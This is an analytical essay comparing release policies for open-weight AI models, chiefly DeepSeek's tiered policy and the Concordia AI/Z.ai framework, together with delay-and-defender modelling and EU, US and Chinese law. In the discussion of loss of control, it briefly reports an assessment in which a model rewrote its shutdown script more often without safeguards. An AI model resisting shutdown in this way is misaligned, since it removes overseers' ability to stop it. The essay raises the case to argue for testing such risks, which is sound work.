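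The comparison also covers only the model as Moonshot released it. An attacker could try to restore the missing skill with further training, and *Deep Ignorance* does not guarantee that this would be hard, because K3.1 Pro kept the programming ability the skill depends on. Still, Moonshot published results with and without the filtering, which developers rarely do, and Maier suggests asking other developers to do the same. A release policy could add a third score, for the filtered model after a serious attempt to restore the removed skill.

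### Models that improve after release

The strongest objection to any test before release, and the one that troubled Marks, is that the weights stay the same while the tools and data used with them improve. Wallace and colleagues say that better supporting software, specialized tools, more training data, or help from other models could have raised gpt-oss's scores.

Attackers can also make more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional security puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought this number might be practical for someone searching open-source code in private, but risky for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, an attacker who can afford ten attempts has about a 10% chance of success. If running the model becomes ten times cheaper, the same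 money buys 100 attempts, and the chance rises to about 63%.

The largest gains so far have come from further training. GLM-5.3 differs from GLM-5.2 only in further training, and its score for building attacks is more than twice as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro is mainly Kimi K3 with more training, and it scored 48 points higher on Moonshot's test even after the filtering. Wallace and colleagues did not expect more training to change gpt-oss's general abilities dramatically, because OpenAI had already trained it extensively. That was plausible for gpt-oss, but the assumption did not hold for the two later models.

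AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together. In results published by NIST, it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step network attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. That was a fair measurement of Kimi K3, but within months Moonshot had trained it into a model that matched Claude Mythos 5 in such simulations. The weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were already public, so anyone with enough skill and money could have attempted similar training with either model. An ordinary criminal could not have paid for it, but a rival developer or a government might have.

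New tools and models often help attackers whether or not they have the old open model. If next year's best model can do most of what an attacker needs, the old one adds little, and defenders have the new model too. But the old model can still matter when the stronger model's safeguards block part of a task and the open model will do that part, because the two together can then achieve what neither would alone.

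Evaluators could also leave a safety margin by setting the limit for release well below the level they consider dangerous. But a margin that covers the largest known gains would come close to banning open models near the frontier. Suppose evaluators decided that 80% on Moonshot's test was dangerous and allowed for a later gain of 48 points, as happened with Kimi K3. The limit would then be 32%, and Kimi K3 would have failed. Such a margin would be easier to justify in biology, where a mistake could be catastrophic and defenses take years, than in hacking, where defenders can use the same model to repair at least some of the flaws in time.

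A smaller margin would be more acceptable if someone regularly checked whether it was still wide enough. Wallace and colleagues were aware that the baseline moves, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Evaluators could follow this advice by retesting the strongest published models every few months with the newest tools, alone and in combination, and comparing the results with a fixed baseline.

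A bad result would come too late to recall the weights, but it could still help defenders prepare and lead to a lower limit for the next release. The UK AI Security Institute also notes that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread. No developer is well placed to do this testing, because the risk comes from all developers' models together and each developer tests mainly its own. Government institutes are better placed because they already test models from several companies.

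## The release policies written so far, compared clause by clause

Two texts from late 2026 have rules detailed enough to apply to a particular open-weight model. One is the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November, and the other is a 12-page policy that DeepSeek posted on its website on December 3. Thinking Machines Lab, Meta and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, have also written about when to release weights.

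### The texts and where they came from

In April 2024 Concordia AI published a report in Chinese on the responsible open-sourcing of foundation models, a forerunner of the current texts. In July 2026 it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory issued *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, a general guide for advanced models. Many of the guide's measures work only if the developer can restrict access to the model, monitor its use and withdraw it. Tse and colleagues wrote the November framework as a companion that replaces the measures that stop working once the weights are public.

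Their framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if users remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model for harm, so the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, such as releasing the model in stages, limiting it to vetted researchers, or hosting it while deciding whether to release the weights. A model enters the red zone when it crosses a "red line", meaning an unacceptable outcome, and then "release is suspended or postponed" until the model is re-evaluated. The red lines, and the "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, come from Framework 2.0.

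DeepSeek's policy starts by comparing the new model with existing ones. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. In each area the model falls into one of three tiers:

- L1: The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard evaluation.
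- L2: The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but trails the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyze how close it comes to the red lines and meet three further conditions.
- L3: The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless the analysis finds a safety margin below the red lines, which the company records internally.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists the three conditions for L2. DeepSeek must reduce the risks, preferably with measures that keep working after release. It must test the model without the safeguards of its hosted service and consider a staged release. Its new ethics committee must also explicitly approve.

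DeepSeek seems to have borrowed a good deal from Concordia AI. It refers to Framework 2.0 for its red lines, and its list of the benefits of open weights, as 程 reports it, follows the executive summary by Tse and colleagues almost phrase by phrase. A common policy has partly begun to form through this copying.

DeepSeek's policy was no longer on its website on December 4, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which is based on copies that other people had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or may be correcting it.

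Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, described its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026. The company calls safe open-weight models "public goods", accepts that nobody can reverse a release, and promises safety testing, staged releases and support for defenders. Two weeks earlier, it had published the weights of its first model, Inkling, and said it would release those of a smaller version after testing, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported.

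Thinking Machines is also studying whether it can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, which would let a developer publish the useful part of a model and withhold the rest. Tse and colleagues mention research that trains selected abilities into removable modules, so far only in small models. These are sensible plans, but the abstract of *A Safe Path to Open Weights* doesn't specify any test result that would stop a release.

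Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 named results that would stop a release. It considered how much a model would help someone cause specific catastrophes involving hacking or chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help, and it would stop developing one that uniquely enabled someone to cause such a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. Özcan and colleagues objected that the framework did not commit Meta to publish anything about how it applied these rules. Meta then released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against these rules. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's current document, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, when they write that developers themselves acknowledge the lack of good methods for monitoring published weights.

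*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers open a model only on "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Developers would build the models, government safety institutes and other experts would assess them and set thresholds, and governments would regulate their use. The think tank's shorter article in Transformer adds that more advanced models should face stricter conditions, and that some weights might one day go only to verified users. Such a restriction can fail if the weights leak, as those of Meta's first Llama models did.

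### The clauses side by side

Three of these texts cover most of the six clauses.

| Clause | Tse and colleagues | DeepSeek | Özcan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Open-weight models near the frontier in a risky area | DeepSeek's own models, with separate decisions for hosting and for weights | Advanced open-weight models |
| Test | Yellow and red lines, after worst-case tests | Comparison with existing models, then red lines | Credible evidence that the risks are manageable |
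| Decision-maker | The developer | The developer, with its ethics committee's approval from L2 upward | The developer, using thresholds from outside experts |
| Conditions | Documentation for green models, restricted access for yellow ones | Measures to reduce risk, and a model card that gives reasons | Stricter for more advanced models |
| Timing | Yellow models start with limited access | Staging considered from L2 upward | After assessment |
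| Enforcement | None | None outside the company | Governments |

The first two tests differ more than the table suggests. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe switching off the filters around the model and testing it again. None mentions retraining the model to bring out its worst abilities, which Tse and colleagues consider necessary. Like Concordia AI's test of V4-Pro, DeepSeek's would therefore not show the worst case.

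DeepSeek's evaluators consider both whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether it tends to use it. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people but has no inclination to do so from one that has the inclination. This distinction makes sense for a hosted model, but it should count for very little with open weights, because a user can train the inclination into the model.

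DeepSeek's policy is broader than Tse and colleagues' on loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their list because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Yet their red zone includes Framework 2.0's red lines for loss of control, so it is unclear whether a developer has to test for it. Concordia AI's own assessment of V4-Pro gives some reason to include the risk, since the model rewrote its shutdown script more often without external safeguards. That evidence is tentative, but missing the risk would be much worse than testing for it unnecessarily.

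Both texts cover upgrades of existing models. DeepSeek evaluates major new versions, and Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in the training data, later training, tools or form of release. This part of the scope clause matters because a rule limited to newly built base models would not have covered GLM-5.3.

DeepSeek's conditions include a license and terms of use that cover the harms it has identified. But it publishes its weights mainly under the MIT license, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). That license allows any use, so to prohibit some uses DeepSeek would need a different license or separate terms that bind everyone who downloads the weights.

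The model card is a more useful condition. DeepSeek says each card will confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, list the risk areas, summarize the results and give the reasons for publishing. Outsiders could at least see when a card is missing or the reasons given are poor.

### One model under two policies

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is better at hacking than every open-weight model but worse than the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 was in roughly this position on hacking tests in August 2026. Suppose also that the new model is weaker than several open-weight models in biology, and weaker than existing open-weight models at manipulation and in the abilities relevant to loss of control.

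Under DeepSeek's policy, the model is L2 in hacking and L1 in the other three areas. One L2 is enough to send the whole release to the committee, since the developer cannot publish the weights without the hacking skills they contain. The developer would have to:

1. evaluate the model in all four areas, then test it again without the service's safeguards;
2. analyze how close its hacking ability comes to the red lines;
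3. reduce the risk, for instance by removing attack material from the training data;
4. consider a staged release;
5. get the committee's approval for the weights;
6. publish the model card.

The hosted service needs a separate approval, so it could open while the committee was still considering the weights. But the policy only requires DeepSeek to consider staging, so the committee could decide against it and the weights could come out on the first day. The biology result would not affect the hacking tier, since the policy does not average across areas.

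The framework by Tse and colleagues applies only to models near the frontier, so it would probably cover this model unless closed models were far ahead. If so, the developer would fine-tune a copy for hacking, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the results with existing tools and closed models.

The zone depends on how the retrained copy performs, not on whether the model is the best open one. If the copy stayed below the yellow line, the developer could publish the weights. If it crossed the yellow line, the developer would have to start with staged or restricted access, and if it crossed the red line, release would stop. The yellow zone seems most likely, because Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of controlled access before publication. The developer would also have to retrain a copy for biology, since refusals can hide a model's capabilities.

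DeepSeek's policy is easier to apply, and developers who use it know early how much work to expect. Using the framework is more likely to reveal what an attacker could do with the weights, but it relies on a "holistic judgment", so two competent teams could put the same model in different zones.

DeepSeek's tiers are less precise than they look because a model's tier can depend on which test is used. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be L1 based on Moonshot's own hacking test, where it scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but at least L2 based on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, where it matched Claude Mythos 5. A developer who wanted to release quickly could choose the first test. The policy leaves such choices to expert judgment and sets no numerical limits, as ChinaTechNews points out.

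### Fixed red lines or comparison with other models

Both texts combine fixed limits with comparison. DeepSeek compares first, and the result determines whether it must consider the red lines. Tse and colleagues instead use comparison mainly to decide how much testing a model needs. A model that exceeds the closed frontier should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below it needs only a simplified evaluation.

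A comparison is easy to make and roughly tracks marginal risk, but the standard changes over time. The table below shows four imaginary releases by different companies, all using DeepSeek's tiers, with invented scores on a hacking test. The last column gives the tier each model would have received in January.

| Month | New model's score | Best open model | Best closed model | Tier | Tier in January |
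|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 58 | 50 | 70 | L2 | L2 |
| April | 56 | 58 | 76 | L1 | L2 |
| July | 72 | 58 | 82 | L2 | L3 |
| October | 71 | 72 | 90 | L1 | L3 |

In ten months the best open model has gone from 50 to 72, and every company has followed the rules. In January, the October model would have been L3, and its weights would have needed a documented safety margin. The same model is now L1 and needs only the standard evaluation, because other companies have released stronger models in the meantime.

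The July release does the most damage. Suppose the red line is at 75 and experts want a 5-point margin, so no model scoring above 70 should be published. The July model scores 72. In January it would have been L3 and would have failed by 2 points. By July the closed models have improved, so the same model is only L2. It still needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but the policy explicitly requires a margin only for L3. The committee could insist on a margin anyway. If it does not, the rule for open models will have loosened because closed models improved, even though their developers published no weights.

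L1 approvals do not raise the standard in this way, since an L1 model is by definition weaker than one already public, but they can still add risk. The strongest open-weight model may need a rack of specialized hardware, while a slightly weaker one runs on a desktop computer that many more people own. DeepSeek's comparison measures capability, so a model could stay in L1 while making an existing dangerous capability much cheaper to use. The tier also depends on the least careful developer. If a company with no policy publishes a very dangerous model, everyone else's slightly weaker models become L1.

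A fixed red line would stop the sequence at 75, however many models came before. But setting the line requires connecting a test score with a real outcome, such as an attack on a power grid, and nobody can do that precisely. The line can also become outdated. A model that could wreck a hospital's computers this year may be harmless once the hospital has repaired them. Marks opposed a permanent ban for this reason.

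Tse and colleagues let the threshold depend on what society can withstand. They judge the danger from where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do. They then weigh that danger against "societal resilience", which includes good computer security and screening of DNA orders. The same model could therefore be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next. DeepSeek's red-line analysis, as 观察者网 describes it, uses the same three factors to judge danger but leaves out societal resilience.

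Including resilience is reasonable, but it gives an optimistic developer an easy excuse to raise the limit. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society at once. A developer in a country with well-defended hospitals would also be releasing the model to people who attack hospitals that have not updated their software for years. The threshold should reflect the worst-defended places, at least where the harm would be severe.

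Both texts account for small risks adding up. DeepSeek's evaluators must record the risk a release adds on its own and its contribution to the cumulative risk. Tse and colleagues warn that releases that are each acceptable can together greatly increase the total risk, and they want developers to review periodically whether the limit for release should change. But neither text sets a maximum for cumulative risk. Without a maximum set beforehand, recording the cumulative risk would not have stopped the July model.

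The comparison should therefore determine how thoroughly evaluators test a model, and the red line should determine whether the developer may publish it. To keep the testing standard from drifting too, developers could compare each new model with the best open-weight models available on a fixed date.

### The safety margin, outside review and breaches

The two detailed texts both treat open release as valuable but sometimes too dangerous. They assess each risk area separately and do not rely on safeguards that users can remove. Both allow staged release and take their red lines from the same source. The remaining gaps are in the provisions that would constrain a developer most.

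Tse and colleagues say that open-weight models should count as dangerous at a lower capability than closed ones, but not how much lower. DeepSeek requires a safety margin for L3 but also gives no number, so a margin of either one point or thirty would satisfy the policy. DeepSeek does not promise to publish the full analysis.

Developers could state the margin as the improvement a model would need to reach the red line. If the red line is at 80 and the retrained model scores 60, the margin is 20 points. Outsiders could compare that figure with the gains earlier models made from further training. The figure would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, so developers have little excuse for keeping it secret.

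Outside review is almost as vague. DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, which should reduce the pressure on evaluators. But the ethics committee that makes the decision has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The people who built the model and the people who will sell it therefore both help decide whether it is safe. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary, but it doesn't have to include any.

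Tse and colleagues want more outside scrutiny, including audits with full access to the weights. They do not say who should carry out the audits or what happens if an auditor and the developer disagree. Özcan and colleagues would give much of this work to government safety institutes. That would add independence, but a Chinese developer might hesitate to hand unreleased weights to a British or American institute, and a British or American developer is just as likely to hesitate to hand them to a Chinese one.

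Concordia AI is the obvious alternative for Chinese developers, but it already has several roles. It helped write the red lines that both texts use, wrote the November framework with Z.ai, and assessed V4-Pro for a fee from DeepSeek. It reported many unfavorable results, so there is no sign that the fee biased the assessment in DeepSeek's favor. But if Concordia has put a red line in the wrong place, both companies will make the same mistake.

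The policies don't specify consequences for breaking them. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). But the policy has no known penalty for ignoring a bad test result, and 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when someone modifies published weights to cause harm. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, they can only recommend that the wider ecosystem respond.

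Some developers have changed their models without publishing a policy of this kind. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced they would reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. This may do more good than a well-written policy nobody follows, but it gives outsiders no rule for judging the next release.

### A merged policy in six sentences

The texts are compatible enough to merge, provided that the red lines take priority over the comparison. The draft below combines them and adds new provisions where they leave gaps. No developer has adopted it.

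1. Scope: This policy covers every general-purpose model, including upgraded versions, that matches the best open-weight model of January 1, 2027 in hacking, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.
2. Test: A developer may publish the weights only if the model stays below fixed red lines, by a margin announced before testing, after evaluators have removed its safeguards and trained it for harm.
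3. Decision-maker: An outside evaluator shared by all signatories, with full access to the weights, decides whether the model passes, and the developer then decides whether to publish.
4. Conditions: The developer gives defenders early access and publishes the test results, the margin and its reasons in the model card.
5. Timing: If the model crosses a yellow line, the developer offers it only as a hosted service for 60 days before publishing the weights.
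6. Enforcement: If a developer breaks these rules, the other signatories announce the breach, and the shared evaluator refuses its models for a year.

The four risk areas and most of the model card come from DeepSeek, and the retraining and the yellow line come from Tse and colleagues. The shared evaluator has the role that Özcan and colleagues give to safety institutes, but its decision is binding. This addresses the unilateralist's curse because a release no longer depends on the most optimistic developer's private judgment. The 60-day delay matches the period Project Zero will give software vendors from February 2027. It is meant for hacking and would be too short for most biological defenses, so the red lines in biology have to be strict enough to work without one.

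The fixed date in the first sentence will overload the shared evaluator within a year or two, because small, cheap models will by then match the best open-weight model of January 2027. The signatories could switch to a later date when they have evidence that defenses have improved. They should not do so merely because stronger models have come out, since that would bring back the moving standard.

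DeepSeek would have to give up its committee's final say on whether a model is safe enough, and retrain models before testing them. Z.ai would have to test clearly for loss of control and hold back a model like GLM-5.3 for 60 days, instead of the two weeks it held back GLM-5.3.

The hardest disagreement concerns a model that crosses a red line when someone outside the agreement has already published an equivalent. DeepSeek's tiers could allow the release of a model slightly weaker than the public one as L1, whereas the merged policy would stop it. Withholding the model would protect few people and send its users to the less careful company. Signatories could make an exception if the evaluator confirmed that the new model was no more capable than the public one, no cheaper to run and no easier to misuse. This exception would not give attackers a more dangerous model than they already had.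 It would, however, allow many more releases after a single reckless one, and an attacker could combine the models or choose whichever was easiest to retrain.

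## Whether developers would keep to a shared policy, and what law adds

The merged policy requires developers to hold back a model's weights for 60 days after a yellow-line result. This delay reduces harm only if defenders use the time better than attackers do and no one outside the agreement publishes an equivalent model first.

### Whom a delay holds back

Withholding weights delays some people longer than others. A spy agency may be able to steal them, and a rich criminal group may buy access through an intermediary, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software can do neither. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses this observation as a set of equations.

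The equations start with a developer that has finished an AI model useful for both attack and defense. It can release the model in four ways:

- controlled access, through a hosted service or vetting;
- an early copy for selected defenders, followed by open weights for everyone;
- open weights with safeguards that users can remove;
- open weights with hardly any safeguards.

Three groups respond to this choice. Sophisticated attackers have the means to look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are many separate organizations and software maintainers.

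Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute, which they might build, steal or download from a rival developer. Each group finds one at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's starting values for λ are 0.95 for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute.

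Publishing the weights at the start raises both figures to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. The main result is that if a model is equally useful to both groups, immediate release adds more for the group that would otherwise have waited longer. The result reverses when defenders find substitutes faster, and it can reverse when the model is much more useful for attack than for defense.

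It also leaves out the opportunistic attackers, who would have had almost nothing without the release. To rank the four options, Commey adds these attackers' misuse, the benefits of open access and the drawback of being unable to recall the weights. With the starting values, giving defenders an early copy ranks first, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards.

That ranking is fragile. Commey tried 2,048 other combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, the early copy in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on which values one tries, so they are not probabilities. A wider range raised the share for controlled access to 32.3%, and a narrower one cut it to 7.7%. Controlled access also did much better when opportunistic misuse was higher, coming first in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest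 quarter of the range for such misuse and 38.2% in the highest.

The early copy is the option closest to a disclosure period. It gives defenders a head start only if they deploy a defense before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the period lasts τ years, the chance of that is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. The first factor is the defenders' chance of winning a race with no time limit, and the second allows for the limit. Commey assumes that defenders take 0.4 years on average, or nearly five months. The table applies the formula to attackers who need about a year on average, as in Commey's starting values, and to attackers who need only three months.

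| Disclosure period | Attackers need about a year | Attackers need three months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 8% |
| 60 days | 31% | 25% |
| Six months | 60% | 37% |
| One year | 70% | 38% |

On these assumptions, a delay as short as Z.ai's gives a typical defender about one chance in eleven of being ready first. A sixty-day delay gives much better odds, but against fast attackers, extending the delay from six months to a year barely improves them. Commey says that nobody has measured any of these rates, so the table can only show how they interact. Paying for patches and passing on reports efficiently would both raise μ. The White House announced a clearinghouse for such reports, Gold Eagle, in July 2026, but has not yet reported how many flaws it has helped to fix.

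Two of Commey's assumptions fit a shared policy poorly. Commey assumes that the groups' waits are independent, but a rival that publishes its weights gives attackers and defenders access on the same day. Commey also assumes that opportunistic misuse stays at 4% of its unrestricted level for as long as the developer controls access, whatever its rivals publish, but a rival's release would give opportunists access too. The equations therefore overstate what one developer can achieve if it alone withholds its weights. What several developers can achieve together depends on who refuses to join.

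### What a hold buys when one developer refuses

Suppose the signatories finish a model today and hold its weights for six months. A developer outside the agreement is three months behind and publishes its own weights as soon as it catches up. Attackers can download an equivalent model after three months, so the hold delays them by at most that long. During the other three months, the signatories lose users to the outsider and protect nobody. In general, the hold delays attackers by at most its own length or the time the outsider needs to catch up, whichever is shorter.

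| Outsider's gap | Delay for attackers | Time the outsider has the market to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Two weeks | Five and a half months |
| Three months | Three months | Three months |
| Six months | Six months | None |
| Twelve months | Six months | None |

If the gap is two weeks, the norm is hardly worth adopting. A three-month gap would cover the 60 days that Project Zero will soon give software vendors, so a norm meant to reduce hacking risks starts to be useful at that length. Even the gap in the last row is too short for a vaccine. Since a hold that outlasts the gap only costs the signatories money, the policy should let them publish early once an evaluator confirms that equivalent weights are already public.

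The length of the delay depends on which developers sign. For example, one developer might reach a capability today and four others after one, three, five and nine months. If only the first signs, its six-month hold delays release by one month. The delay grows to three months if the second also signs, five if the third does too, and the full six if the fourth joins them. But if the second refuses, the delay is one month even when all the others sign. The first refuser to reach the capability limits the delay, as Joliot's laboratory did in 1939.

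The leading open-weight developers are currently close in capability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and about a month later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which was much better at building attacks. If Moonshot had held K3 for six months and Z.ai had ignored the agreement, the hold would have delayed open access to such capabilities by about one month. That month would have added to the existing lag of two to ten months behind closed models, but Moonshot would have waited six months for little benefit.

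### Why a developer might break the agreement

Open release has been good business for some Chinese companies. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, on why the company moved to open release. Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, but after DeepSeek's success with R1, its leaders concluded that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from its hosted service. Li added that a Chinese company had to publish its weights to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API".

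A developer in this position loses a lot by waiting. Customers compare its model with whatever else is available that month, and a model that comes out six months late may no longer be among the best. Moonshot promised to release K3's weights within twelve days of the model's launch and uploaded them a day early.

National strategy adds to the pressure. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights partly makes up for this shortage, since developers worldwide then improve the models for free. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to the published models. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the free models to Huawei's telecom equipment, which made other countries dependent on a Chinese supplier.

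Cheung and Wang's further reason is that Chinese ministries, banks and the military want to run models offline on secret data. This is a weaker argument for publication than it looks, because a developer could give its weights to a ministry without publishing them.

American companies worry about losing the same customers. Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* argues that people will adopt the best models wherever they come from. An August 2026 article in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world toward Chinese models without slowing China. Both argue against restrictions much heavier than a 60-day hold, but an American developer that had to wait while a Chinese one did not would make the same complaint, with some justification.

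### Why a developer might comply

Developers sometimes have a financial reason not to publish weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max without releasing the weights, although it has published most of the Qwen family. According to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything and its managers wanted the revenue from the hosted service. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers in America struggle to raise capital because investors see little profit in a free product. A company that wants to sell access first would find a hold easy to accept. Commey warns that such a company may also withhold more than is good for society, since it keeps the revenue while defenders elsewhere bear the burden.

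Governments can also press developers to restrict releases. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. About five weeks later Z.ai announced that it would delay GLM-5.3. The timing suggests the two may be connected, but Z.ai gave safety as its reason, while the ministry's concern was foreign access. A government that wants to keep technology from its rivals may support a delay but oppose giving foreign defenders early copies.

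Fear of liability is a weaker motive so far. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to software that generates text or images. A victim has to show that the provider was at fault as well as that harm occurred. This could make a written norm more valuable, because if most developers retrain their models for harm before publishing them, a court can ask why the defendant did not.

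Customers push developers both toward and away from a shared policy. Some want evidence of testing, but many choose open weights because no supplier or government can take them away. They were reminded of the risk of losing access on June 12, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two best models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders.

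Hedlin proposes that the US government set criteria for performance and safety, and promise to pay a large sum to any American company once it delivers an open-weight model that meets them. The criteria could include a waiting period, although Hedlin does not suggest it, and developers would then have a financial reason to comply. The tens of billions of dollars he has in mind would be a lot to spend on a 60-day delay alone, but the money would also pay for models that people want.

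Developers' record so far suggests that short holds are realistic but that long ones are unlikely while a model is still competitive. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model, as did DeepSeek with R1 and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Moonshot and Z.ai waited between eleven days and two weeks in 2026. xAI waited about a year before publishing the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, but by then the model was well behind the frontier. General safety practice is uneven too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which are based on three continents.

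### European law

Of the three legal systems here, only the EU's has general safety duties that apply to open-weight models as such, under the AI Act adopted in 2024. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. It waives the first two duties for models under a free and open-source license if the weights and basic information about the model are public.

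That waiver ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that limit. The developer must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under its timetable, the Commission could start enforcing these duties in August 2026. The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including Chinese developers.

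The limit is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of computation used in training rather than how dangerous a model is. Training takes roughly six calculations per active weight for each token of data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. That is a third of the limit, although V3 was one of the strongest open models of its day. An efficient developer can therefore stay below the limit with a capable model unless the Commission intervenes.

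The Act doesn't require developers to wait or get permission before publishing a model. The Commission may ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that is too late once the weights are openly published, so the Act's practical effect on open-weight models depends almost entirely on the testing it requires before release.

### American law

American policy has mostly favored openness. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to collect evidence and build the capacity to act later. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* sets out the trade-offs behind this advice. Restrictions might keep biological tools from attackers, but they would hamper safety research and could drive talent abroad. The risks would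 also remain if other countries kept publishing weights.

The Biden administration's last attempt at a rule, in January 2025, required a license to export the weights of advanced closed models but did not cover published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models.

Export controls are nevertheless the strongest tool the government has. Cremean (2026) explains that they cover information and technology as well as goods. The order to Anthropic in June was the first time the United States had applied them to an AI model. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

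The same rules generally do not cover information and software that is already public. A company may therefore need a license to sell foreigners access to a closed model, but anyone can share published weights without one. This is awkward for a release policy, because publishing the weights takes them outside the rules. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese legal scholars conclude from this exclusion that Chinese models on Hugging Face can spread in a way American regulators find hard to block. It is unsettled whether the government could stop an American company from publishing weights in the first place. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech.

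In the summer of 2026, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. They accused Chinese developers of distillation (training a model on another model's answers) without permission. The industry's July letter was largely a response to this. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that the companies wanted the law to target theft and not distillation itself, which every major laboratory uses. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that the same legal duty to reduce risks should apply to open models as to closed ones. Federal law contains no such duty. A June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary framework, under which the government can see the most capable models up to 30 days before release.

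### Chinese law

China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026. A national standards committee wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It is separate from the Concordia AI framework that DeepSeek used for its red lines.

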